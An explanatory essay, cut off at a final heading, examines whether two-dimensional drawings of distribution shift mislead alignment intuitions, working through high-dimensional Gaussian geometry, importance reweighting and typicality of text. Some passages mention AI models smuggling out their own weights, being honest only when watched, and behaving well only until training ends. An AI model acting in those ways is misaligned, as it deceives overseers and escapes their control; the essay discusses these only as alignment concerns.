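# Do low-dimensional pictures of distribution shift mislead intuitions about AI alignment?

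## What do the pictures show, and what do people infer from them?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples that never quite match the inputs they get later, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because developers can check a system only on the inputs they have, while the system will act on inputs they never saw. People usually explain this danger with two-dimensional drawings. But a language model works on long strings of text and on vectors with thousands of coordinates, where some familiar facts about distance and overlap no longer hold. Critics say the drawings give people false intuitions about how an AI system might fail.

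### The terms

A distribution assigns a probability to every input that could turn up. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it later meets. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey, give the usual formal version. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, and E the environment, with e_s for training and e_t for later use. A shift has occurred when

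P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t).

The Y in this formula is easy to overlook. If a company changes its chatbot's safety policy, the same request may call for a different answer, and that counts as a shift even though the inputs haven't changed.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would be very unlikely to produce it. For text there is no agreed test.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. An embedding is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. The dimension of a space is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in it, so a sheet of paper has two dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, represents each token in 4,096 dimensions, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026).

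Two more terms concern training by reward. A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers use in place of what people want, such as the output of a reward model that has learned to predict human ratings. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, it is d²/2 nats, so a shift of one standard deviation gives a divergence of half a nat and a shift of four gives eight.

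### Two overlapping blobs

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, becomes a round blob in two dimensions, dense at the centre and thinner outwards. The simplest drawing of distribution shift shows two of these blobs, one for training and one for later use, with the second moved to the side. Liu and colleagues use curves instead, blue for the source of the training data and green for the target, to illustrate shifts in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. One example is a change of image style, where a classifier learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

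Two equal blobs drawn on a page share 80% of their probability when their centers are half a standard deviation apart, and 62% when they are one standard deviation apart. The shared part falls below 5% only at about four standard deviations.

That overlap also makes a standard remedy look natural. Importance reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. If the blobs' centres are one standard deviation apart, an example at the centre of the training blob gets a weight of 0.61, and an example two standard deviations from there towards the target gets 4.5. The training points in the overlap stand in for the target distribution, so reweighting can't represent regions that have no training points. Liu and colleagues also note that people usually can't write down the two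 distributions for complex data, so practical methods get their weights in other ways, such as from the examples that a first, simpler model gets wrong.

The same reasoning appears in work on text. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines when a detector of AI-written prose trained on one language model's output also catches another's. In its plot of the texts, the cluster for Gemini 3 Pro Preview spreads into those of Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the study attributes detectors' good performance across these models to that overlap. Better evidence comes from its measurement of how often a simple classifier confuses two models' texts, which it used as a proxy for how close their distributions are. This error rate correlated with how well a detector transferred from one model to the other (r = 0.755). Overlap measured in the data can therefore help predict how well a detector transfers.

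The drawing shows both blobs as fixed, but they move when a chatbot is in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model's outputs influence its users, who adapt their prompts, and that later fine-tuning changes the model again. It compares robustness under these conditions to monitoring a dynamical system.

### A map of land and water

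The second, richer drawing is a map of generalisation in Seth Herd's LessWrong post *Broadening the training set for alignment*. The map goes back to his years (about 2000 to 2022) in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain. Herd objects to sorting test inputs into just two groups, those from the same distribution as the training data and all others. He argues that inputs should instead be judged by how far they lie from the training data and in which respects.

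On Herd's map, land stands for inputs that the training data cover, and water stands for inputs on which the network generalises badly. It is in effect an error map, which colours each point of a two-dimensional input space by how wrong the system is there. Herd explains it with forks, which his laboratory trained networks to recognise. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, sits near the edge of the island. If the network learned from forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies in a lake, because training data surround it but none closely match it on the one feature that matters, the number of tines. A fork with two or six tines lies in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are ordinary but its number of tines is outside the range of the examples. A backlit wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea.

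In Herd's analogy, a model is out at sea if developers train it as a chatbot and hope its good conduct will carry over to running the world. His example for the bay is an otherwise flawless future Claude that notices that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings whose welfare counts. His remedy is to extend the land by training on a wider range of situations. Developers could include scenarios in which a user argues that the model must smuggle its own weights out to prevent a disaster, or in which a strong argument suggests that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. They could also vary features that shouldn't affect the model's behavior, as one might render forks with odd surface patterns. Herd calls the analogy loose and does not claim to know how much the remedy would help.

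One commenter found the map helpful but still could not apply it. The commenter understood what a distribution meant for a network that approximates a function of real numbers, but not for sequences of tokens, which have no natural order of meaning. Asking researchers for a couple of years had not cleared this up. One could measure perplexity, roughly how poorly the model predicts a text, but that seemed circular because the out-of-distribution inputs would then just be the ones the model predicts poorly. The commenter could name texts that seemed clearly inside the distribution and others that seemed clearly outside it, and so considered the problem unsolved but not hopeless.

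The research literature supports this reader's view. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary blurry for models that learn from web-scale text, and *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the training mixture is usually opaque, which makes it hard to say what the mixture covers. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes OOD detection for natural language as underexplored. Its baselines include the circular measure, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token in its context. Suresh and colleagues avoided the difficulty by building a case in which the answer is known, which nobody can do for a model trained on much of the internet. They trained a small character-level model from scratch on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, and then added typos, which had to be OOD for that model.

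Herd replied that he did not know how to characterise the space either, and thought nobody did. By "relevant dimensions" he had meant very abstract ones, such as ethics, harmlessness or instruction-following, and he thought it clear that language models have internal features for such things. He used honesty as an example of what can go wrong. A developer who rewards honesty may hope to strengthen a general honesty feature, but the network has probably also learned a feature for being honest when someone can tell, and the training could mostly strengthen that one instead.

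A second commenter objected that the map has only two dimensions, while a language model's internal vectors have something like 8,000. In a space with that many dimensions, a shortish step in a random direction from the bay would almost certainly end deep at sea, but the map suggests a fair chance of landing on the beach. The commenter agreed that the effects Herd describes are real and important, but said that any drawing a human can visualise would be rather misleading about them.

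These two answers are compatible because they concern different kinds of movement. The random step changes thousands of coordinates at once, in no particular direction. Going from four tines to six, or from honesty under observation to honesty in general, changes one meaningful property. If what matters for safety varies along a few such directions, a map of those directions might be sound even though a map of the whole space is not. Someone would still have to find those directions, and Herd offers no method for doing so.

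### A curve that leaves its data

The third drawing is a graph of scattered points with a curve that fits them well but shoots up or down beyond the last point. Jeremy Howard (2026) uses this picture to argue about language models in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Howard created ULMFiT, an early method of training a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it for a particular task. He says language models can't go outside their distribution because that type of mathematical model can't do it, or at least can't do it well. When one fits a curve to data in two dimensions and leaves the area the data cover, "the curves disappear off into space in wild directions", and he thinks language models do the same in more dimensions.

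A fitted curve can swing wildly outside the data because of a term too small to notice within it. For example, if all the data lie between −1 and 1, the term 0.01x⁹ never exceeds 0.01 in that range but adds about 5 at x = 2. This growth comes from the ninth power, and a straight line through the same points would continue at the same slope. The drawing therefore shows how high-degree polynomials behave, but not which kind of curve a language model resembles.

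Howard has other reasons as well. Several times a day in his own research, he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid". He regards a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in the programming language Rust as a translation of existing compilers, because it reproduced a design choice that no one else had copied and that Chris Lattner, who created one of those compilers, now considers a mistake. He had also heard from mathematicians that the Paul Erdős problems AI had recently solved could be solved by combining closely related known results.

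That last point quickly became outdated. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. If this still counts as recombination, then recombination can achieve a lot, and calling a task "outside the distribution" rules out less than it seemed to. Howard partly concedes this when he says that the training distribution is so large, with so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows the limits.

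The everyday evidence is also circular. When a model suddenly starts giving bad answers, Howard concludes that he has fallen outside the training data. But if he uses the failure to locate the boundary of the data, he can't also use that boundary to explain the failure. To avoid the circularity, someone would have to identify which requests lie outside the data before seeing the model's answers.

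### Six inferences

People take more from these drawings than their authors put into them. Six beliefs come up repeatedly, and each is at least roughly true on paper:

1. Training data fill the middle of a region.
2. A small shift leaves most of the old and new distributions overlapping.
3. Error grows smoothly with distance from the training data.
4. Failures lie far from normal inputs.
5. An optimiser has to travel to those far places in order to exploit them.
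6. Wider training data fill the gaps.

The idea of a filled middle appears in Howard's description of the area that the data cover. It is correct for a two-dimensional blob, because 86% of the points fall within two standard deviations of the centre and the density is highest at the centre. Herd expresses the belief about small shifts when he says that a test on a new fork of similar design is out of distribution, "but not by much". He thinks most current evaluations of AI models are like that.

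The third belief often appears in explanations of distributional shift on LessWrong. In these accounts, ordinary systems do well on average while deployment resembles training, but catastrophic behaviour that was very rare on the original inputs can become probable as deployment moves further away. Some measurements partly fit this. Suresh and colleagues put typos into the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and accuracy fell as the number of typos rose. GPT-4o mini scored 82.1% on clean questions, 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words and 68.8% with typos in 75% of them, so more than half of the total loss came with the first 5%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% on clean questions to 51.0% with typos in 5% of the words. Error did grow with distance, but it grew faster at first than a reader expecting a gradual rise would have predicted.

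The belief that failures lie far from the training data often rests on reversing a claim about unfamiliar inputs. The essay *My understanding of the alignment problem* warns that a model may behave arbitrarily badly when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. This does not imply that familiar-looking inputs are safe, but an error map with solid green land and blue water suggests that they are. Writers on LessWrong have noticed one exception. A system that can tell training from deployment might behave well only until a wrong answer has real consequences, even if the input looks much the same as before.

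Hardly anyone states the fifth belief outright, though it fits a common practice. Developers who train a language model against a proxy reward r often maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β sets the price of departing from it. The blob drawing supplies an intuitive reason. The reward model learned from ratings of ordinary answers, so its scores should be sound near home, and an optimiser that stays near home should not find the places where they go wrong. Whether it has to leave home to find them is a separate matter, and the penalty does not settle it.

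Herd's post is the clearest source for the last belief. He writes that shrinking the lakes as far as possible would make training cover deployment, and that this would help, though he can't say how much. The commenter who had asked about the shape of the distribution was more doubtful. They suspected that in such a sparse, high-dimensional space, covering even a slightly larger part would either thin the training data by many orders of magnitude or require many orders of magnitude more of it.

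## What happens to a Gaussian blob as dimensions are added?

Two of these beliefs, that training data fill the middle of a region and that a small shift leaves most of the overlap intact, come from looking at a Gaussian blob. They are easy to check because we can calculate exactly how a Gaussian behaves in any number of dimensions. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has d independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When d = 2, it is the round blob on the page.

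### The empty middle

Call a random point X = (X₁, …, X_d). By Pythagoras, its squared distance from the centre is

‖X‖² = X₁² + X₂² + … + X_d².

Each term averages 1, because the average square of a coordinate with mean 0 is its variance, which is 1 here. The squared length is the sum of d such terms, so it averages d. Each term has variance E[Xᵢ⁴] − (E[Xᵢ²])² = 3 − 1 = 2, and variances of independent terms add, so the squared length has variance 2d and standard deviation √(2d).

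If the squared length is d + u, with u small compared with d, then the length is √(d + u) ≈ √d + u/(2√d). The standard deviation of u is √(2d), and dividing that by 2√d gives 1/√2. So the length is about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d becomes.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves without approximation that the mean length is always within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length never exceeds 2. He also drew 100 random points in 1,000 dimensions, and their average length was 31.61, compared with √1,000 ≈ 31.62.

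In two dimensions, a point's distance from the centre averages 1.25 with a spread of 0.66, so distances vary widely. In 1,000 dimensions, the average is 31.6 and the spread is 0.7, only 2% of the average. The points form a thin shell around an empty middle. The chance that a point lies within two units of the centre falls from 86% in two dimensions to less than 1 in 10⁹⁸⁴ in 1,000.

This sounds wrong because the density is still highest at the centre, about 10²¹⁷ times higher than in the shell. But the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and there is far more volume further out. At distance r, the density falls as e^(−r²/2) while the volume of a thin shell grows as r^(d−1), and their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). As *typicality addendum* (2020) points out, it is a mistake to expect the distance from the centre to follow half a bell curve, which it does only when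 d = 1. The shell is an example of a typical set, a collection of outcomes that carries almost all the probability but may leave out the single most probable outcome.

*High-Dimensional Spaces Are Counterintuitive, Part Three* (2005) gives the example of plotting 100 characteristics of six billion people, very few of whom would be near the middle on every axis. If the characteristics were independent and "near the middle" meant the middle 80% on each, about one person would qualify.

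A solid ball behaves the same way. In d dimensions, shrinking its radius by a fraction ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, so the outer 1% of the radius holds 2% of a disc but 99.996% of a 1,000-dimensional ball. Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, notes that the argument works for any shape that contains all the shrunken copies of itself. An island of this kind, which is mostly interior on a two-dimensional error map, would have nearly all its volume close to its boundary in 1,000 dimensions.

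Plots of high-dimensional data often show a filled blob, even when the data lie in a thin shell, because they show only two coordinates. Any two coordinates of a standard Gaussian form a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, so the plot is a correct projection of the shell. A dot at the centre of the plot is still about 31.6 units from the centre of the full space because of the 998 coordinates the plot leaves out. Klartag proves a similar result for data that aren't Gaussian. If the data have mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates and equal variances, and they lie in a thin shell, almost every one-dimensional projection of them is approximately a bell curve.

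The thin shell depends more on the coordinates being independent than on their being Gaussian. Klartag shows that independent coordinates with variance 1 give a thin shell as long as none of them has very heavy tails, but that coordinates that are merely uncorrelated may not. In his counterexample, half the points lie on a sphere of radius √(d/2) and half on one of radius √(3d/2), or about 22 and 39 when d = 1,000. Every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, yet the points' distances from the origin fall into two widely separated groups. We would need to measure text data to know whether it is more like the independent case or this one.

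### Nearly everything is at right angles

We can draw a second point Y, independent of X, and treat both as arrows from the centre. Their inner product, ⟨X, Y⟩ = X₁Y₁ + … + X_dY_d, is zero when the arrows are perpendicular. Each term has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has mean 0 and variance d. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which is about d. The cosine is therefore close to 0 when d is large, with a standard deviation of about √d/d = 1/√d.

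For d = 1,000 that spread is 0.032, or about 1.8 degrees. Two random directions are within five degrees of a right angle 99.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% in two dimensions. Klartag explains this geometrically. Whichever point on a high-dimensional sphere is chosen as the north pole, most of the surface lies within roughly 1/√d of the equator. So if the first direction points to the pole, the second almost certainly points near the equator.

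Because the arrows to two random points are nearly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance between the points of about √(d + d) = √(2d). For d = 1,000 that is 44.7, and Wegner's simulated points were 44.65 apart on average. Random points are nearly all the same distance from one another, which makes "nearest neighbour" a much less useful distinction than it is in two dimensions.

No single drawing captures all of this, so Wegner uses three for the d-dimensional cube with sides from −1 to 1. One has straight edges because the cube is convex. Another has long spikes because the corners are √d from the centre, while the middle of each face stays at distance 1. The third shows where the volume is. He warns that all three are still drawings of a two-dimensional cube.

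### Small differences add up

To see what happens to overlap, take a standard Gaussian as the training distribution and move every coordinate by 0.1 standard deviations to get the distribution in later use. Nobody looking at one coordinate would notice much. By Pythagoras, the distance between the two means is

δ = √(d × 0.1²) = 0.1√d,

which is 0.14 for d = 2 and 3.16 for d = 1,000.

If someone is given a point that is equally likely to come from either distribution and has to guess which, the best rule is to choose the nearer mean. This depends only on the point's position along the line joining the means, so the problem has one dimension. Wegner shows that the projection of a standard Gaussian onto a fixed vector has a variance equal to the vector's squared length, so projecting onto a unit vector along this line always gives a standard deviation of 1. The guesser therefore has to separate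 two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres δ apart. The best cut-off is δ/2 from each centre, so the guess is right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is 53% for d = 2 and 94% for d = 1,000.

In this example, the rule amounts to adding up the coordinates. The shift adds 0.1 per coordinate, or 0.1d in total. The random variation partly cancels, so it grows only as √d. The ratio of the two is 0.1√d, which is also the distance between the means.

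KL divergence adds up too. Let p be the training density, q the later one, and μ the vector from the first mean to the second. Dividing one Gaussian formula by the other gives

ln [q(x)/p(x)] = ⟨μ, x⟩ − δ²/2.

Under q the average of ⟨μ, x⟩ is δ², so the divergence is δ²/2, the same as for two bell curves on a line. Each coordinate contributes 0.005 nats, so the divergence is 0.01 nats in two dimensions and 5 nats in a thousand.

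| Every coordinate shifted by 0.1 | d = 2 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0.14 | 1.0 | 3.16 | 6.4 |
| Best classifier is right | 53% | 69% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Shared probability | 94% | 62% | 11% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 20.5 |

The last column uses the number of coordinates in a Llama 3.1 8B token vector, though nothing here implies that those coordinates are independent.

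The same effect occurs with other distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work through an example with coin tosses, where the divergence is again the number of tosses times the divergence of one toss. If one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time, the best guess about which coin was tossed is right 55% of the time after one toss. After a thousand tosses, it is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the fair coin gives about 500 heads and the other about 600.

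### What this does to importance weights

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is also the weight that importance reweighting gives each training example. The formula above implies that the logarithm of this weight has mean −δ²/2 and standard deviation δ over the training examples. For d = 2, most weights fall between 0.86 and 1.14, so reweighting is a small correction.

For d = 1,000, the average weight is still 1 but the median is 0.007. The 5.7% of examples with a weight above 1 account for 94% of the total, and the highest-weighted examples, about one in 1,300, account for half. The estimate for the later distribution therefore depends on a tiny fraction of training examples, which a small training set may not contain.

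Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under fairly general conditions, reweighting samples to match a target distribution takes roughly e^KL examples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplied the samples. More precisely, if s is the typical fluctuation of the log-weight under the target, then e^(KL + O(s)) examples are sufficient and e^(KL − O(s)) are necessary. Here KL is five nats, which gives e⁵, or about 150 examples. But s is 3.16, and e^3.16 is about 24, so 150 is only a rough guide. A training set of 150 has an 11% chance of including any of the highest-weight examples that together carry half the weight.

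An older approach uses the variance of the weights and requires far more samples. In the same example, its benchmark is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance involves squared weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the large ones. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from both kinds of measure, and from others, without assuming a large sample.

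The choice of measure matters less than the exponential growth. At 4,096 coordinates, the same shift of 0.1 per coordinate gives e^20.5, or nearly 800 million examples. Failure may also be hard to notice. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance observed in the sample to decide whether an estimate has settled, because a sample that has missed all the heavily weighted examples can look stable.

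### Dimension alone does nothing

In the example above, the distance between the means grew with the number of dimensions, d, a condition that popular accounts tend to leave out. If the total distance stays fixed, the overlap doesn't depend on d.

To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the first one runs from one mean to the other. Rotation changes neither distances nor the shape of a standard Gaussian, so the two distributions now differ only in their first coordinate. The other d − 1 coordinates have the same distribution in both, so they cancel out of the ratio q(x)/p(x). Two blobs whose means are one standard deviation apart therefore overlap by 62% in any number of dimensions. The classifier's accuracy, the KL divergence and the distribution of the importance weights also stay the same.

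So the belief about small shifts holds if "small" refers to the total distance, but it can fail badly if "small" refers to the shift in each coordinate. Adding a thousand coordinates that don't shift leaves the overlap unchanged, but adding a thousand that each shift slightly can nearly eliminate it.

An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows the same thing without Gaussians. Consider paths across an n-by-n grid that move only up or right. In one distribution, every path is equally likely. In the other, a fair coin toss determines each step until the path hits the far edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. For n = 1,000, a path has 2,000 steps, but the KL divergence between the distributions is only about 2.6 nats, and e^KL is about 14. The distributions differ mainly in how early the path reaches the edge.

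*Dimensionality's Blessing* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2018) states that slightly moving the centre of a high-dimensional sphere leaves almost no overlap with the original. This is right if the movement is a fixed fraction of the radius, a condition the statement omits. A ball of radius 1 has a spread of only about 1/√d along any line, so moving it by 0.1 is a shift of about three spreads for d = 1,000 and ten for d = 10,000. The paper's theorems also divide the squared distance between means by the number of coordinates, so the total distance has to grow as √d for that quantity to stay constant. The mathematics is sound, but a reader would be wrong to imagine two fixed blobs pulling apart as dimensions are added.

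Measurements on images show that comparing a shift with the radius can mislead. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, used an image generator trained on pictures of dogs. Such a model turns random noise into a picture, and running it backwards turns a picture into a noise-like vector, here with 196,608 coordinates. They ran it backwards on pictures of dogs, human faces, bedrooms, churches, galaxies and simulated turbulence. Any two vectors of the same kind were about 610 apart, while the centre of the dog vectors was only 26 to 61 from the centres of the others. A linear classifier still told dogs from each other kind with 97% to 100% accuracy, although clouds with these proportions would look thoroughly mixed if drawn on paper. The spread in a typical direction is about 1, so a gap of 26 is large even though it is a small fraction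 of 610. Some of the gap may be sampling noise, since two estimates of the same centre would be about 20 apart if each were an average of 1,000 vectors. The classifier's accuracy on test images is therefore better evidence than the gap that the kinds are separated.

Dimension does matter to someone who doesn't know which way the distribution has moved. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a shifted point's squared distance from the old centre averages 1,010 instead of 1,000, with a spread of about 45. Checking how far points lie from the centre would almost never reveal the shift, although someone who knew its direction could identify 94% of points correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite a result of this kind for separating a mixture of Gaussians, which requires centres about d^(1/4) apart. For d = 1,000, that distance is 5.6, more than the 3.16 between centres in the example. More sophisticated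 algorithms work with a gap that doesn't grow with d.

### A random step from the bay

One objection to Herd's map, raised in the comments on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, is that a shortish random step from the bay would almost certainly end deep at sea. We can use these formulas to test that objection.

Start from a typical point x of a standard Gaussian and add a step s of length r in a random direction. The new squared length is

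‖x + s‖² = ‖x‖² + r² + 2⟨x, s⟩.

The component of x along the direction of the step is a standard normal variable, Z, so the last term is 2rZ. The first term is about d, so the sum is about d + r² + 2rZ. The r² term always increases the sum, while 2rZ is equally likely to increase or decrease it. The point therefore moves outward with probability Φ(r/2), which is 69% for a step of length 1 and 93% for a step of length 3.

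But the point doesn't move far outward. A step of length 3 adds 9 ± 6 to the squared length, while squared lengths in the shell already vary by ±45 when d = 1,000. The point's distance from the centre goes from 31.62 to about 31.76, well within the shell. A step of length 10 adds about 100, enough to make the point look unusual, but that step is nearly a third of the shell's radius. If the training data were a standard Gaussian, a short random step would not take the model outside the shell where that data lies.

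The commenter's point about the beach is better supported. Suppose reaching land requires moving in one particular direction, such as towards a more familiar number of tines. In two dimensions, a random step of length r moves an average of 0.64r along that direction, forwards or backwards. In 1,000 dimensions, it moves an average of only 0.025r, because almost all of the step goes into the other 999 directions.

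Whether moving in those directions leaves the training distribution depends on the distribution's shape. Suppose the training inputs vary in only ten of the 1,000 directions and are constant in the rest. The part of a random step perpendicular to the surface they occupy would then be 99.5% as long as the step itself, so even a short step would end in a place unlike any training example. The model might still give the right answer there if it ignores the directions in which the point has moved. How errors are distributed around normal inputs is a separate problem, which the geometry of the sphere affects in surprising ways.

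The commenter also said that random walks in high-dimensional spaces practically never come back and keep getting "more lost". After k steps of length r, a walker's squared distance from the start averages kr² in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, individual walks vary widely around that average and often double back. In 1,000 dimensions, each step is nearly perpendicular to the displacement so far, so almost every walk of moderate length ends close to r√k from its start.

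In 1921, George Pólya proved a theorem about a walker on a grid who moves to a random neighbouring point at each step. The walker is certain to return to the start eventually in one or two dimensions, but in three or more there is a chance of never returning.

After n steps in d dimensions, the walker is typically about √n from the start, somewhere among roughly n^(d/2) grid points. The chance of being exactly at the start is about 1/n^(d/2), ignoring constants and the fact that a return takes an even number of steps. Adding these chances over all n gives the expected number of returns, which is infinite for d = 1 and d = 2 and finite for d = 3 and above. The probability of ever returning is about 34% in three dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it is about 1 in 2,000, which is roughly the chance that the second step reverses the first.

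A point that wanders at random is sure to return close to where it started in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more. Someone who relies on a two-dimensional picture may therefore wrongly expect a model that drifts at random in a higher-dimensional space to return to familiar inputs.

### Real shifts have a direction

Like Herd's examples, however, most real changes in a model's inputs do not resemble a random step. When users switch languages, or a chatbot starts to manage a company's accounts, thousands of coordinates may change together systematically. Whether the model has learned how to respond then depends on whether its training data varied enough in the directions of the change.

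Ordinary linear regression makes this precise. Suppose λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and rᵢ is the variance of the later inputs along it. With m training examples and noise of variance σ², the error that comes from imperfectly estimated coefficients is approximately

(σ²/m) × (r₁/λ₁ + r₂/λ₂ + …).

If the training variances in two directions are 1 and 0.01 and nothing shifts, the bracket equals 2. If the later inputs swap the two variances, it rises to about 100, because the predictions now depend heavily on a coefficient that the model estimated imprecisely from the training data. If all the variance moves to the first direction instead, the bracket falls to 1.01. The total variance is the same in all three cases, but the first shift multiplies the error by about 50 and the second roughly halves it.

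Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, extend this kind of analysis to a simple neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. They calculate its exact error for Gaussian inputs in the limit where the number of input dimensions, examples and hidden units all grow together. For shifts that keep the overall scale of the inputs the same, they define a partial ordering by difficulty, which determines which of two comparable shifts gives the higher error. Some shifts improve performance. The setting is narrow because only linear relationships are learnable in that limit, but the direction of a shift clearly matters there even though the inputs are high-dimensional.

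The harmful directions also depend on the model. In an example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, moving a character to another part of the image typically hurts recognition by a fully connected network but has little effect on a convolutional one, which applies the same filters at every position. The images are equally far from the training data for both networks.

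## Does text behave like a high-dimensional Gaussian?

The formulas for a standard Gaussian assume that coordinates vary independently, but the words in a text depend on one another. As with a Gaussian, the most likely texts still differ from typical ones. The vectors that represent text, however, form clumps and uneven shapes instead of one smooth shell. It also matters which vectors we mean, because the term "input space" can refer to three different spaces in a language model.

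### Three spaces and their distances

Text itself is a sequence of discrete tokens, so no sentence lies halfway between "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank refused the loan". We can measure the distance between two sentences by counting the token changes needed to turn one into the other, but this reflects meaning poorly. Those two sentences differ by one word and mean opposite things, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word. Straight lines and round blobs don't make sense for sequences, but likelihood and KL divergence do, because sequences have probabilities.

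Embeddings are vectors, so we can measure straight-line distances and angles between them. A language model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and other systems compute a single vector for a whole text. The token table is only a finite set of points, so the midpoint between the vectors for "cat" and "dog" will normally not be the vector of any token.

Hidden activations are the vectors that a model computes from the embeddings, layer by layer. The activation for "bank" depends on the words before it. We can again measure straight-line distance, but *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) points out that two nearby activations can lead to very different predictions, and two distant ones to nearly the same prediction. The paper therefore uses the Fisher information metric, which measures how much a small step changes the next-token probabilities.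 In the final layer, the model scores each token t by the inner product of the token's vector w_t with the activation, plus a constant. The squared length of a small step v is then the variance of ⟨w_t, v⟩ across the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A step that raises every token's score equally has length zero, because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

The same shift can therefore be tiny in one space and large in another, and a drawing of two blobs doesn't show which space it depicts.

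### The likeliest text is not a typical one

Sequences have a counterpart to the thin shell of a Gaussian, which is easiest to see with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most likely single sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular sequence of 900 heads and 100 tails is less likely by a factor of 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵. But there are about 10¹⁴⁰ such sequences, so getting 900 heads is far more likely than getting 1,000. The all-heads sequence will almost certainly never come up, and the number of heads falls between 881 and 919 about 96% of the time.

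The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. A coin toss has an average surprise, or entropy, of

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats.

The typical set contains the sequences whose surprise per toss is close to H. The all-heads sequence isn't one of them, because its surprise is only 0.105 nats per toss, well below H. The typical set has roughly e^(1,000 × H) ≈ 10¹⁴¹ members, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences.

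This works because the surprise of a sequence is a sum over its tosses, and sums of many independent terms stay close to their averages. The surprise of a text under a language model is also a sum, with one term for each token given the tokens before it, but the terms aren't independent. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version of this result that doesn't need independence. When a model generates a long text, the surprise per token is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the distributions it drew the tokens from. The paper illustrates this with a toy model that has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, which is the same coin with "repeat" in place of heads. The toy model's most likely long text is one token over and over, which it would practically never write.

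Suppose real text has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an average surprise of 2.5 nats per token. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, of which about e²⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁸, are typical. A string of random tokens therefore has about one chance in 10³⁹¹ of being typical. But a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ passages of that length, fewer than one in 10⁹⁵ of the typical ones. Almost every ordinary paragraph is new to the model, so we can't define an out-of-distribution text as one that the model has never seen.

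One possible definition of out-of-distribution text is text outside the model's typical set. Mudireddy and colleagues compared the surprisal of several kinds of text under Llama 3.1 8B (how improbable the text is according to the model) with the average expected under the model's own probabilities. Text generated by the model stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value, even when it was repetitive or ungrammatical. Surprisal was several standard deviations too high for a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT, and several too low for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. The model had memorised the *Alice* passage so well that it gave each correct next token a probability of about 99%. Mudireddy and colleagues note that it would still probably depart from the original after about 100 tokens if it generated the passage by random sampling.

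The texts most clearly in the training data fell outside the typical set, and so did a well-written magazine article. Part of the article's excess surprise may come from the method, which lowered the expected surprise by keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Still, typicality under a model mainly shows whether a text resembles the model's own output, not whether the model can handle it.

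### High likelihood does not prove familiarity

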